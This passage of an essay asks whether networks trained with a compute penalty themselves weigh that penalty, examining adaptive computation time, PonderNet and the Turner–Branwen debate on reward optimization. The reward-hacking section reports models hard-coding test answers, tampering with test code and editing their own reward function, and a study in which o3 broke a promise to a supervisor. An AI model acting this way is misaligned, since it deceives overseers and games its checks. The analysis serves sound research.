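| Capped | 10,100 tokens, chance 0.46 | 12,900 tokens, chance 0.48 | never stops |

Halving the per-token penalty changes the penalized optimum's stopping point on all three problems but not the aspiration rule's. The rules also respond differently to difficulty. With a ceiling of 0.8, the aspiration rule always takes about $3s$ tokens, so its runs lengthen as progress slows. The penalized optimum's runs lengthen only until $s$ is about 29,400, then shorten, and once $s$ reaches 80,000 the best policy is to answer immediately.

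To make the aspiration rule optimal, a redescription would have to change the penalty on computation from problem to problem. The penalty that justifies stopping at 0.76 is 0.00001 on the quick problem and a quarter of that on the slow one. On the capped problem, no positive penalty would justify going on forever, as the rule does. Someone could instead change the value scale so that only a chance of success of at least 0.76 has any value. But a maximizer with that scale would give up on the capped problem at once if it knew about the ceiling. That scale also differs from the one in the objective, which values every increase in the chance of success equally.

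Simon's aspiration levels fall when a search goes badly, so a fixed level is a somewhat unfair version of his view. Suppose the level starts at 0.76 and drops by 0.1 after every 10,000 tokens. The model now stops after 10,000 tokens on the quick problem, 20,000 on the slow one and 30,000 on the capped one. It no longer runs forever, but it uses the most tokens on the capped problem, where a maximizer that penalizes token use would stop earliest.

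Training on a compute-penalized objective could still produce an aspiration rule. Suppose a network can learn only one fixed aspiration level, and half its training problems are quick and half are slow. The level with the best average score is 0.70, at which the network stops after about 8,300 tokens on quick problems and 33,300 on slow ones. It stops too early on the quick problems and too late on the slow ones, but gets 96% of a perfect maximizer's score. Retraining with half the compute penalty would raise the best level to 0.75. A change in stopping behavior when the penalty changes is therefore evidence of maximization only if the network has not simply learned a new level. It is harder for an aspiration rule to match a maximizer's pattern of stopping across problems under a single penalty.

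Engineers who add stopping rules to reasoning models have run into capped problems. A common design measures the model's confidence in its current answer at intervals and stops the model when confidence passes a threshold. On hard datasets, many runs never reach the threshold and use up the whole token budget. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) adds a lower threshold that rises as the model uses more tokens, so the system also stops the model if its confidence doesn't rise fast enough.

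They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with mixtures of problems it could and could not solve within the budget. When three-quarters of the problems were solvable, the upper threshold alone produced most of the token savings. When half or fewer were solvable, adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens. Reasoning stopped at the upper threshold on most solvable problems and at the lower threshold on most unsolvable ones.

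The lower threshold is a rough test of progress, so it makes an aspiration rule behave more like a rule that puts a price on each token. But Wang and colleagues' design has no such price. Users set an acceptable error rate, and the method uses problems with known answers to find thresholds that should keep errors below it. Among those, it chooses the ones that waste the least computation. For a given error rate, the thresholds are the same whatever tokens cost.

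## The case that the objective belongs to training and not to the trained network

The maximization reading takes a formula that engineers wrote for training and attributes it to the trained network. Reinforcement learning textbooks often take a similar step when they describe an agent as maximizing its reward. AI researcher Alex Turner objects to this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argues that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to change the network, making some actions more likely in some situations. The trained network then acts on the dispositions those changes produced, which need not include pursuing reward.

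Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button each time the AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the AI to do this, such as a link between seeing trash straight ahead and reaching for it. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could try to take control of the button. But training has never strengthened a decision made for that purpose, so Turner sees no reason to expect the AI to try.

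Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. An example is an AI that would rather have its reward button pressed than have the trash put away. The definition is about what an agent chooses, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

Turner argues that selecting networks for high reward need not produce networks that pursue reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that optimize for it. Selection for reward also favors anything that accompanies reward in training. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects just as strongly.

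Stopping can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that on every training problem, the benefit of another step first falls below the compute penalty just after the network has checked its answer once. A network that compares the benefit with the penalty then stops at the same points as one that always stops after a single check. Both get the same score, so training on that score doesn't favor either.

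In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods, like the one that trained R1, reinforce rewarded actions without using a model of the environment to predict their consequences. Adaptive computation time uses a loss instead of a reward, but Turner thinks a similar lesson applies to losses because they also work by changing the network.

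### Bottle caps and learned optimizers

A system doesn't necessarily optimize a quantity just because the quantity would be much lower if the system were absent or did something random. Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle cap keeps far more water in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object, and the person who designed it did the optimizing. Filan's liver keeps Filan's bank balance much higher, since Filan couldn't earn money without it, but it would be odd to say that the liver is optimizing the balance.

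The definition can also exclude real optimizers, as Filan points out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. A homeowner might calculate the best price and hold out for it, while a relative stands ready to insist on the same price if the owner wavers. The owner is optimizing, even though the house would sell for the same price without the owner's calculation.

Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside the system, but when reviewing the post later, knew of no definition that did this successfully. One commenter suggested a behavioral test instead. A superintelligent bottle cap trying to stay on its bottle would succeed in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people tried to remove it. For a network that learns when to stop, the equivalent test is whether it still stops at the right time when the problems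 or the penalty for computing change.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents internally. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may or may not be one, and if it is, its objective can differ from the training objective.

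"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, the agent would earn the same reward whether it aimed for doors or for red things. If it is then put in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. Once training ends, the agent's output no longer depends on the training objective.

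"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the objective a network uses from the one its behavior appears to optimize. Anything has an objective of the second kind. A bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which tells us nothing about it. The same problem arises when we invent a price to fit whatever threshold a seller uses.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training will produce a network that optimizes. Training has a total amount of optimization $P$ to spend on $N$ kinds of problem, each needing its own policy. It uses up $f(x)$ of this to build a network that can do an amount $x$ of optimization by itself on whatever problem it meets, and divides the rest among the $N$ kinds. Each problem then benefits from

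$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Building in one more unit of $x$ adds 1 to this total and subtracts about $f'(x)/N$. This is worthwhile as long as $f'(x)$ is less than $N$, so more varied problems favor networks that do more of their own optimizing, and reasoning models face very varied problems. But Hubinger and colleagues also hypothesize that a penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it favors heuristics that training has worked out in advance. If they are right, penalizing a network for computation makes it less likely to use computation to weigh the penalty. They present these ideas as theoretical considerations and did not test them.

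### The reply that networks do optimize reward

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks Turner's essay has misled many readers. Branwen argues that it applies only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of agents, and that humans and language models do optimize reward. Branwen thinks the essay's argument fails even for model-free methods, because a training algorithm that does no planning can produce a network that plans.

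Branwen's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. Training rewards a simple network with no memory for pulling the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, because it has only learned to go left. The same algorithm can also train a network that receives a record of its past rewards, with the reward occasionally switching levers during training. After training, with its weights frozen, this network might pull the wrong lever about five times after a switch and then change levers. It has learned to follow the reward because the reward kept moving during training.

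Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found evidence that model-free training can produce planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found plans in the agent's internal activity, and altering these plans changed its behavior. The plans emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation. This supports Branwen's claim about what training can produce, although a plan for moving boxes need not have reward as its goal.

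Turner responds to the point about planners by saying that the essay never denied that some systems optimize reward. One example is an algorithm that searches directly for the actions with the highest reward. The stopping algorithm Kalayci and colleagues wrote for language models is similar, since it calculates its threshold from the cost of generating another answer.

Turner and Branwen still disagree about AlphaZero, which plays board games by combining a search through possible moves with a network that estimates how good each position is. Turner thinks the whole system doesn't necessarily optimize reward, because its search relies on learned estimates that may track something else, such as capturing pieces. Branwen replies that enough search corrects those estimates, so the system will sacrifice pieces whenever that makes winning more likely. In Branwen's view, the network only stores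 approximate results of the search to save time.

But Branwen also accepts that the process can run the other way. Planning takes a lot of computation, and engineers often train a heuristic that needs less to imitate a planner. A short rule that switches levers when recent rewards are too low could replace the network with a memory. In more careful statements, Branwen says that the outcome depends on the environment, the network and the amount of training, and that there is no sharp line between the two cases.

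Another critic of Turner's essay proposed distinguishing the algorithm's target from the policy's target and avoiding "the agent's target", which could mean either. In these terms, an objective that penalizes computation is the training algorithm's target, and may or may not also be the policy's. Similarly, biologists can say that evolution optimizes genetic fitness without implying that people try to maximize it.

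### What reward hacking is evidence of

Branwen's main evidence about language models is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. Turner responded in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, that people use the term for two different behaviors. One is gaming the specification of the task, as when a model writes the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. The other is optimizing reward, in which a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. Turner says nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. When Anthropic gradually encouraged a Claude model to modify its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

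Turner withdraws one of the original arguments, that an agent couldn't come to pursue reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022 but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce one spontaneously. A published result would refute this prediction if it showed a model that chose reward over the finished task more than 70% of the time, in varied settings, by trying to influence the reward signal itself.

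Some commenters doubted that the distinction matters. One said "get reward" usually means doing things that would make an untampered reward function give a higher value. Another thought models like OpenAI's o3 do something close to this, because solving the task seems to be their goal and they will tamper with testing code to reach it. A third thought even literal reward-seeking was plausible and compared it to drug addiction.

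The claim that a network maximizes when it chooses when to stop requires only the weaker kind of reward optimization. The network could weigh a better answer against more computation without trying to raise the number that the training program records. It might not falsify a step counter even when it could, and so fail Turner's test for a reward optimizer, yet still stop at the best tradeoff between answer quality and computation under the training objective. Turner's doubts about reward optimizers therefore don't refute the claim, but the more general point that training strengthens whatever led to a good score does weaken the inference behind it.

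Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models respond to what they believe earns reward. They took versions of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the system that grades the model rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

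Late in the training run, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks broke the promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. For an earlier version of the model, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is good evidence for part of Branwen's claim, because the model's behavior depended on its beliefs about reward, and more so after more training. It doesn't settle Turner's prediction, which requires a model to interfere with the reward signal.

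Reward hacking alone would have been weaker evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) notes that a model can hack out of habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without considering how it is graded. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes such habits from the pursuit of reward. Stopping early could be such a habit too.

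### Where the price goes in adaptive computation time

Adaptive computation time shows more concretely what happens to the price. After step $n$, the network has a hidden state $s_n$, a list of numbers containing the results of its computation so far. The halting unit turns this into a number between 0 and 1:

$$h_n=\sigma(W_h s_n+b_h)$$

Training sets the weights $W_h$ and $b_h$, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network adds up the values of $h_n$ and stops when the total reaches 0.99. If $h_n$ is 0.3 at every step, it stops after four steps.

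The price $\tau$ appears nowhere in this formula, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. It affects training through the slope of the loss. For every step before the last, Graves calculates this slope as

$$\frac{\partial\hat{\mathcal L}}{\partial h_n}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_n}-\tau$$

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so the term $-\tau$ always pushes $h_n$ up, toward stopping sooner. The other term pushes it down when stopping sooner would make the answer worse. Every training update therefore depends on both accuracy and the time penalty. After training, the network computes halting values from hidden states without using the loss. Multiplying $\tau$ by ten at that point would not change when the network stops. To study different time penalties, Graves trained new networks, 20 for each value of $\tau$.

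The program that learned a threshold of 0.8 at the ticket machine is in the same position. It contains the number 0.8 and nothing that separately represents the price of a ticket, so it still stops at 0.8 if the price changes after training. If the price drops from 0.02 to 0.005, the program nets 0.875 per game when it could net 0.90. If the price instead rises to 0.10, it nets 0.40 when it could net 0.55.

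A defender of the maximization reading can reply that a trained network may contain the price in another form. The hidden state could include an estimate $m$ of the marginal return, and training could set the weights so that

$$W_h s_n+b_h=k\,(c-m)$$

where $k$ is a large positive number and $c$ is a constant that reflects the price. The halting value would then jump from near 0 to near 1 when the marginal return fell below $c$. A network like this would be weighing returns against a price, although it couldn't change the price.

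The same halting unit can also implement an aspiration level. If the hidden state includes the network's confidence $q$ in its answer, the weights could produce $k(q-a)$, and the network would stop when its confidence passed the level $a$. If the hidden state includes a count of steps, the weights could make the network stop after a fixed number. We can't tell which of these rules a network has learned from the halting unit's formula or from the loss.

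### What would count as the network weighing the price

One way to show that a network weighs the penalty for further computation is to find an estimate of the marginal return inside it. Researchers often look for such quantities with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a quantity from a network's hidden states. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes can partly predict how far a reasoning model has got through its reasoning. It warns that this isn't conclusive evidence that the model tracks its progress, because the probes may partly be detecting how many tokens the model has generated and how long its reasoning is likely to be.

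A model's progress through an attempt also differs from the marginal return on continuing, because the model may be near the end either because it is about to succeed or because it is about to give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) draws a related distinction between registering that a problem is difficult and deciding how to distribute further work on it. A model that writes more on harder problems registers difficulty in this sense, but it may not estimate what more work would achieve.

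A convincing demonstration would require intervening on the network's estimate of marginal return, as Bush and colleagues did with plans. Researchers could raise the suspected estimate while leaving the problem and the model's confidence unchanged. If the estimate governs stopping, the network should compute for longer. If only changes in confidence affect when it stops, it is probably using an aspiration level.

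The other way is to change the penalty for computation and tell the network. This is possible with language models but not with Graves's networks, which can't take in such information. Some reasoning models already receive an effort setting that represents such a penalty. For models that don't, researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by teaching one copy of a model that graders deduct points for every token and another that graders score only correctness, then comparing how long each copy reasons. Stating the penalty in the prompt is less reliable, because a model may recognize the statement as a test and do what the testers seem to want.

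If the copies differ, that still doesn't prove that either is weighing the benefit of more tokens against the penalty for them. The model might have learned to shorten every answer by the same proportion when graders dislike length. A maximizer's response would depend on the problem. In the earlier example of a quick problem and a slow one, halving the penalty per token raises the optimal length by about 2,800 tokens on the quick problem and 11,000 on the slow one. A model that simply wrote 20% more would add about 2,400 and 5,200.

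A similar check works for the ticket machine. Suppose a program receives the price as an input and has learned the best threshold for every price. The tickets then start showing numbers between 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, and the program sees enough of them for the change to be detectable. At a price of 0.02, the best threshold rises from 0.8 to about 1.72, but a program that has learned only which threshold goes with which price will still use 0.8.

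A network could pass one of these tests and fail the other. One trained with a single compute penalty might estimate marginal returns well but have no way to respond to a new penalty. Another might respond to the penalties it is given by using a table learned in training. The best evidence that the network itself weighs the penalty would be an internal estimate of marginal return that controls stopping, together with a response to new penalties that varies correctly from problem to problem. Someone who accepts Friedman's "as if" standard would require less evidence.

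The objection from training shows that we can't infer what a network pursues, or how it decides to stop, from its training objective alone. It doesn't show that the network pursues something other than that objective. The network with a memory in Branwen's example learned to follow the reward because no fixed habit would have earned as much. For the same reason, training on varied enough problems and penalties for computation could favor a network that weighs the penalty, if the network can learn to do so and the weighing doesn't use more computation than it saves.

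## What adaptive computation time and PonderNet are trained to minimize

Kinniment's argument applies to a network only if engineers trained it on task performance minus a penalty for computation. The standard examples are adaptive computation time, from 2016, and PonderNet, from 2021. Both methods came from Google DeepMind and predate today's reasoning models, though some recent language models use descendants of them. Each method adds to the task loss a term that depends on when the network stops. For adaptive computation time, this term is a penalty for computation, although the training updates apply it only roughly. PonderNet's term combines a penalty for computation with a bonus for making the stopping time unpredictable.

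### The ponder cost

Graves worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and ordinarily update a hidden state once per item. His networks can make several updates per item, and an extra input indicates whether an update is the first for its item.

The halting values $h_n$, whose running sum ends the computation at 0.99, also decide how much each step counts toward the answer. Call the last step $N$. Each earlier step gets a weight equal to its halting value, and the last step gets whatever remains:

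$$R = 1-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n$$

The network's answer is the average of its outputs $y_n$ at all the steps, using these weights:

$$y=\sum_{n=1}^{N-1}h_n\,y_n+R\,y_N$$

A network that stops at step 4 outputs a weighted average of its answers from all four steps. Graves expected nearly all the weight to settle on one step as training converged, so the averaging would make little difference.

The ponder cost for one item is $N+R$. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (Figurnov, Collins and colleagues, 2016), which applies the method to image recognition, gives an example in which the first three halting values add up to 0.4 and the fourth takes the sum past the limit. The network has taken four steps and the remainder is 0.6, so the ponder cost is 4.6.

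$N$ alone measures the computation, but gradient descent needs a quantity that changes slightly when the weights change slightly. $N$ stays at 4, for example, until it jumps to 3 or 5, so the ponder cost also includes $R$, which changes smoothly between the jumps. $R$ is never negative, so the ponder cost is never less than the number of steps.

The $\mathcal P$ in Graves's loss, $\mathcal L+\tau\mathcal P$, is the sum of the ponder costs over all the items in a sequence. Graves added this penalty because networks with no limit tend to compute for as long as they can. He set its weight, $\tau$, by hand and found that the networks' behavior was quite sensitive to it. He wrote that a more principled choice should be possible if computation time and errors had a common measure, such as money. Without one, the engineer has to choose the exchange rate between them, which Simon thought people usually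 lack, and the chosen rate may not reflect any real cost.

The loss formula is what the maximization reading requires. Yet Figurnov and colleagues describe the resulting policy in satisficing language, as one that stops as soon as the features are "good enough". That language is understandable, since the trained network stops when the sum of its halting values reaches a fixed level, 0.99. But 0.99 is not an aspiration level in Simon's sense, because the halting values may or may not track how good the answer is.

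### What the training updates respond to

If training raises the halting value of an early step by a small amount, the same amount of weight moves from the last output to that early one. The remainder shrinks, so the penalty falls by $\tau$ times the amount moved, which is the source of the $-\tau$ in the slope of Graves's loss. Leaving aside the hidden state, which works in the same way, the other part of the slope is

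$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_n}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial y}\,(y_n-y_N)$$

Training raises a step's halting value when moving weight to that step from the last one adds less than $\tau$ to the task loss per unit of weight moved.

This resembles the condition for the priced optimum, but differs because the saving per unit of weight is $\tau$ however far apart the two steps are. Moving weight from the tenth step to the first saves no more than moving it to the ninth, although an answer from the first step would make nine further steps unnecessary.

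The jumps in $N$ cause a larger discrepancy. Suppose the halting value is the same at every step and training slowly raises it from 0.25 to 0.33. At 0.25 the network takes four steps and the ponder cost is 4.25. Just below 0.33 it still takes four steps, and the cost has fallen gradually to 4.01. At 0.33 the halting values add up to 0.99 after three steps, so the network stops there and the cost drops to 3.34. Because Graves treats $N$ as constant when calculating the slope, the updates reflect the gradual fall of 0.24 but not the sudden fall of 0.67, which leaves out about three quarters of the total fall.

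Graves acknowledges this approximation and thanks several researchers for pointing out the jumps, which an earlier version of the paper had missed. The approximation seems to do little practical harm, and Figurnov and colleagues found that ignoring the jumps did not impede training on images. But it matters when testing the maximization reading by calculating where a maximizer would stop given a penalty of $\tau$ per step. The updates push toward fewer steps, as they should, but they don't follow the exact gradient of the stated loss, so a network could learn to stop at a different point even if training went well.

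### Parity and the other tasks

Graves's main test was parity. Each input is a list of 64 numbers. Between 1 and 64 of them, chosen at random, are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0, and the network must determine whether the number of 1s is odd. The whole list arrives as a single item, so an ordinary recurrent network gets only one update. Such networks were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Graves also trained networks with adaptive computation time, 20 at each of many time penalties between 0.0001 and 1. At penalties of 0.03 or less, their mean error was below 5%.

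The time penalty per step is in the same units as the task loss, so we can compare the two directly. A network that gives each of two answers a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69. At a penalty of 0.03, going from a guess to a certain and correct answer makes up for about 23 extra steps. At a penalty of 0.1, it makes up for about 7. If the best method a network can learn takes longer than that, guessing immediately gives a lower total loss. Some of the networks that failed at high penalties may therefore have been doing what a maximizer would do, like McCall's worker who stays out of the labor market.

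How computation varied with difficulty also fits the maximization reading fairly well. When the penalty on computation was too high, networks used about the same amount of it on every input, and their errors rose sharply as inputs got harder. At intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to difficulty, generally faster when the penalty was lower.

When the penalty per step was small, however, networks trained on the same loss took very different numbers of steps, and many of them were still accurate. At a penalty of 0.0001, fifty unnecessary steps add only 0.005 to the loss, so training does little to discourage them. Networks can therefore come close to the lowest possible loss and still stop at quite different points.

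The same thing may explain an odd result on a second task, in which the network applied a chain of up to ten logic gates to a pair of bits. With time penalties of 0.01 or less, the method cut the error rate from around 20% to almost zero, and from five gates upward the networks took more steps for longer chains. But some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. A network that fully minimized the penalized loss would do this only if the extra steps helped. Graves suggests that the networks learned one method for short chains and another for long ones.

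Addition best supports the maximization reading. The networks learned to add numbers of up to five digits at every time penalty Graves tried, and those trained with the highest penalties used close to one step per digit, which is about what efficient long addition requires. The penalty appears to have removed only unnecessary steps.

Results on more natural tasks were weaker. On sorting, the method cut the error from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation. It made little difference to accuracy in predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. The networks did use more computation at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, but not at random ID numbers.

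### Networks that lowered the penalty without saving steps

An arguably more natural alternative to the ponder cost is to treat each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step and penalize the expected number of steps. In a footnote, Graves reports that networks trained this way learned to "cheat". They set the first halting value just below the threshold, kept the next ones at zero, and stopped at a much later step. The penalty was small because almost all the probability was on the first step. The networks also made the output at the last step much larger than the first, so that it dominated the average despite its small weight.

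Suppose the first halting value is 0.98 and the network really stops at step 10. The expected number of steps is then

$$0.98\times 1+0.02\times 10=1.18$$

If the last output is a thousand times the size of the first, it contributes about twenty times as much to the answer despite its small weight. The network uses ten steps, but the objective penalizes it for only 1.18. Graves's ponder cost for the same network would be 10.02. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) describes the same trick in deep networks with many halting decisions.

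This is good evidence for maximization in training, because gradient descent lowered the penalty in a way the engineers hadn't thought of. It doesn't show much about whether a network trained with a penalty on computation will compute sparingly, since these networks kept computing while their penalty stayed low. They also didn't need to represent the penalty to end up this way. A defender of the maximization reading therefore has to take the objective exactly as written, and can't assume that a term meant to limit computation will limit it.

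### PonderNet's stopping distribution

PonderNet does treat halting as a matter of probability. After each step, the halting unit gives the probability $\lambda_n$ of stopping there if the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is

$$p_n=\lambda_n\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

In use, the network makes a random draw after each step to decide whether to stop. When it stops, it answers with its output from that step. It doesn't average its outputs across steps, so it gains nothing by making a late output very large.

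During training, PonderNet computes an answer at every step up to a limit and averages the losses $\mathcal L_n$ of these answers. The full loss is

$$L=\sum_n p_n\,\mathcal L_n+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$$

Here $g$ is the engineers' chosen distribution of stopping times, called the prior. It has the same probability $\lambda$ of stopping at every step, so a prior with $\lambda=0.1$ stops after ten steps on average. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

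$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)=\sum_n p_n\ln\frac{p_n}{g_n}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Banino and colleagues argue that naively minimizing the number of steps is not necessarily a good objective, even for a network that performs well. They prefer matching a prior because it makes the network try different stopping times, may help it generalize, and puts the extra term in the same units as the usual task losses. They add that it discourages the network from pondering for longer than the prior. A little algebra shows that the loss does contain a penalty for longer pondering.

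### A price and a bonus for unpredictability

The prior's probability of stopping at step $n$ is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^{n-1}$, so its logarithm falls by the same amount with every step. Substituting this into the KL term gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,g)=-\beta\ln(1-\lambda)\;\mathbb E[n]\;-\;\beta H(p)\;+\;\text{constant}$$

$\mathbb E[n]$ is the expected number of steps, and its coefficient, $-\beta\ln(1-\lambda)$, is the penalty per step. $H(p)=-\sum_n p_n\ln p_n$ is the entropy of the stopping distribution, which measures how unpredictable the stopping time is. The constant doesn't depend on what the network does. Truncating the prior at a maximum number of steps and rescaling its probabilities to sum to 1 changes only the constant.

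On the parity task, Banino and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. The penalty per step is then higher when the prior favors stopping sooner, rising from 0.00105 when $\lambda=0.1$ to 0.023 when $\lambda=0.9$.

The entropy part is a bonus, and it can outweigh the price. With $\beta=0.01$, a prior of $\lambda=0.1$ and no step limit, the constant is 0.022 and the term works out as follows:

| How the network stops | Average steps | Price of the steps | Entropy bonus | Total penalty |
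|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at step 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.023 |
| With probability 0.5 at each step | 2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| With probability 0.1 at each step, like the prior | 10 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0 |
| Always at step 10 | 10 | 0.011 | 0 | 0.033 |

When a network always stops at the same step, its stopping distribution has no entropy, so PonderNet's penalty rises by 0.00105 with each additional step. But the penalty is lowest for a network whose stopping distribution matches the prior, which averages ten steps. A network that stops with probability 0.5 at each step averages only two, yet its penalty is higher. The term therefore penalizes stopping too soon as well as too late, whereas a penalty proportional to the number of steps would never penalize stopping too soon.

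Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov found the link between priors and per-step penalties four years before PonderNet. They chose the same kind of prior as PonderNet because it gives the same penalty per step as adaptive computation time, with $\tau=-\ln(1-\lambda)$. Their objective is task performance minus $\tau$ for each expected step. They left out the entropy bonus because it would produce a spread of stopping times, and they wanted a single best stopping time for each input. Their objective is therefore closer to task loss plus a per-step penalty than either PonderNet's objective or the updates Graves used. On image recognition, networks trained with it matched adaptive computation time's balance of speed and accuracy.

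The difference shows up clearly on a single problem. Suppose a network's loss is 0.69 after one step, when it is only guessing, then 0.05 after two steps and 0.045 after three or four. If the network could choose its stopping probabilities freely for this problem, PonderNet's loss would be lowest at

$$p_n\propto g_n\,e^{-\mathcal L_n/\beta}$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and $\beta=0.01$, the probabilities of stopping at the four steps are about 0, 0.26, 0.39 and 0.35.

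With only the per-step penalty and no entropy bonus, the network should stop at the third step every time, because that step improves the loss by 0.005, almost five times the penalty, and the fourth improves nothing. With the bonus, PonderNet's best policy stops there only 39% of the time and goes on to a fourth step more than a third of the time. Such a network can still be called a maximizer if the entropy bonus is part of what it maximizes, but then it doesn't always stop when the next step would improve the loss by less than the penalty.

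### PonderNet on parity

On parity, PonderNet networks trained with a prior of $\lambda=0.1$ settled at about three steps, although the prior's average was ten. Banino and colleagues found that PonderNet solved the task with every prior they tried except $\lambda=0.9$. It was also more accurate than adaptive computation time and used fewer steps. In their experiments, adaptive computation time solved parity with only a few values of the time penalty, and its results varied a lot between runs. Graves had reported better results, perhaps partly because he allowed networks 100 steps and Banino and colleagues allowed only 20.

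The loss doesn't support the conclusion that the penalty reduced the networks' average from ten steps to three. If a network's answers were equally good from the third step on, the loss would be lowest at an average of about nine steps, because the network could match the prior over the remaining steps without losing accuracy. For a network to average about three, its later answers have to be slightly worse. Even a rise of 0.01 in the prediction loss with each step after the third would lower the best average to about 3.5.

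Training might well produce such a rise. The stopping probabilities decide both when the network stops and how much each step's answer counts in training, so a step at which the network rarely stops gets little training. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) emphasize this double role in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*. They trained some networks with a fixed weight on each step's answer, then added a simple rule that stopped the networks when they were confident. In several settings, these networks matched or beat networks that had learned when to stop. The main problem with the learned method seemed to be its effect on the intermediate computation.

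PonderNet's halting rule helps determine how much a further step improves the answer, whereas the ticket machine's odds are fixed and the player only has to find the best threshold for them. A network that begins to halt at step 3 gets better at answering at step 3, which makes halting there a better choice. Training can therefore settle on halting at step 3 without a fair comparison with the alternatives.

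The failure at $\lambda=0.9$ is harder to reconcile with the maximization reading. Each extra step there adds only 0.023 to the loss. The whole KL term for always stopping at step 3 is about 0.047, whereas guessing has a task loss of 0.69. If three or so steps were enough to solve parity, as they were with the other prior, the networks that failed were far from the minimum of their objective. In that case, maximization can't explain their failure as it could for Graves's networks at high time penalties, where the extra steps could add more to the loss than solving the task would remove.

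A likely explanation is that the prior kept the later steps from learning. Early in training, the answers are equally bad at every step, so only the KL term affects when the network stops, and it pulls the network toward the prior. With $\lambda=0.9$, the third step then gets less than 1% of the weight in training.

Banino and colleagues also tested PonderNet on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. Although PonderNet was not meant to minimize steps, their network solved all 20 tasks using 1,658 steps, about a sixth of the 10,161 that a network of the same design had needed with adaptive computation time. They attribute PonderNet's efficiency to a natural form of Occam's razor but don't explain how it works.

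### Later objectives with no price

Several recent methods have dropped the penalty on computation altogether. They use looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, so each loop is one step of computation.

*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called RL-Halting. During training, the network samples a stopping time from its own stopping distribution, and the training program scores only the answer at that step. The reward is the negative task loss, with a small entropy bonus. The objective has no penalty for extra loops. Kuo and colleagues wanted networks that work reliably on longer inputs than those in training, and they state that they did not design the method to save computation.

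Still, a network trained this way to add binary numbers tends to stop sooner when the numbers are shorter, so a network can use less computation on easier problems even if its training didn't penalize computation.

Stopping early isn't a sign that a network is a satisficer. When Kuo and colleagues removed the entropy bonus, the network learned to stop at nearly the same small number of loops every time, although there was no penalty for using more. Graves had expected the opposite, that networks with no such penalty would run as long as possible. To explain a similar collapse in a PonderNet-style network, Kuo and colleagues suggest that some steps get slightly more weight early in training, improve faster as a result, and then get even more weight. If this also happens in RL-Halting, the number of loops a network settles on may depend on which steps improve first.

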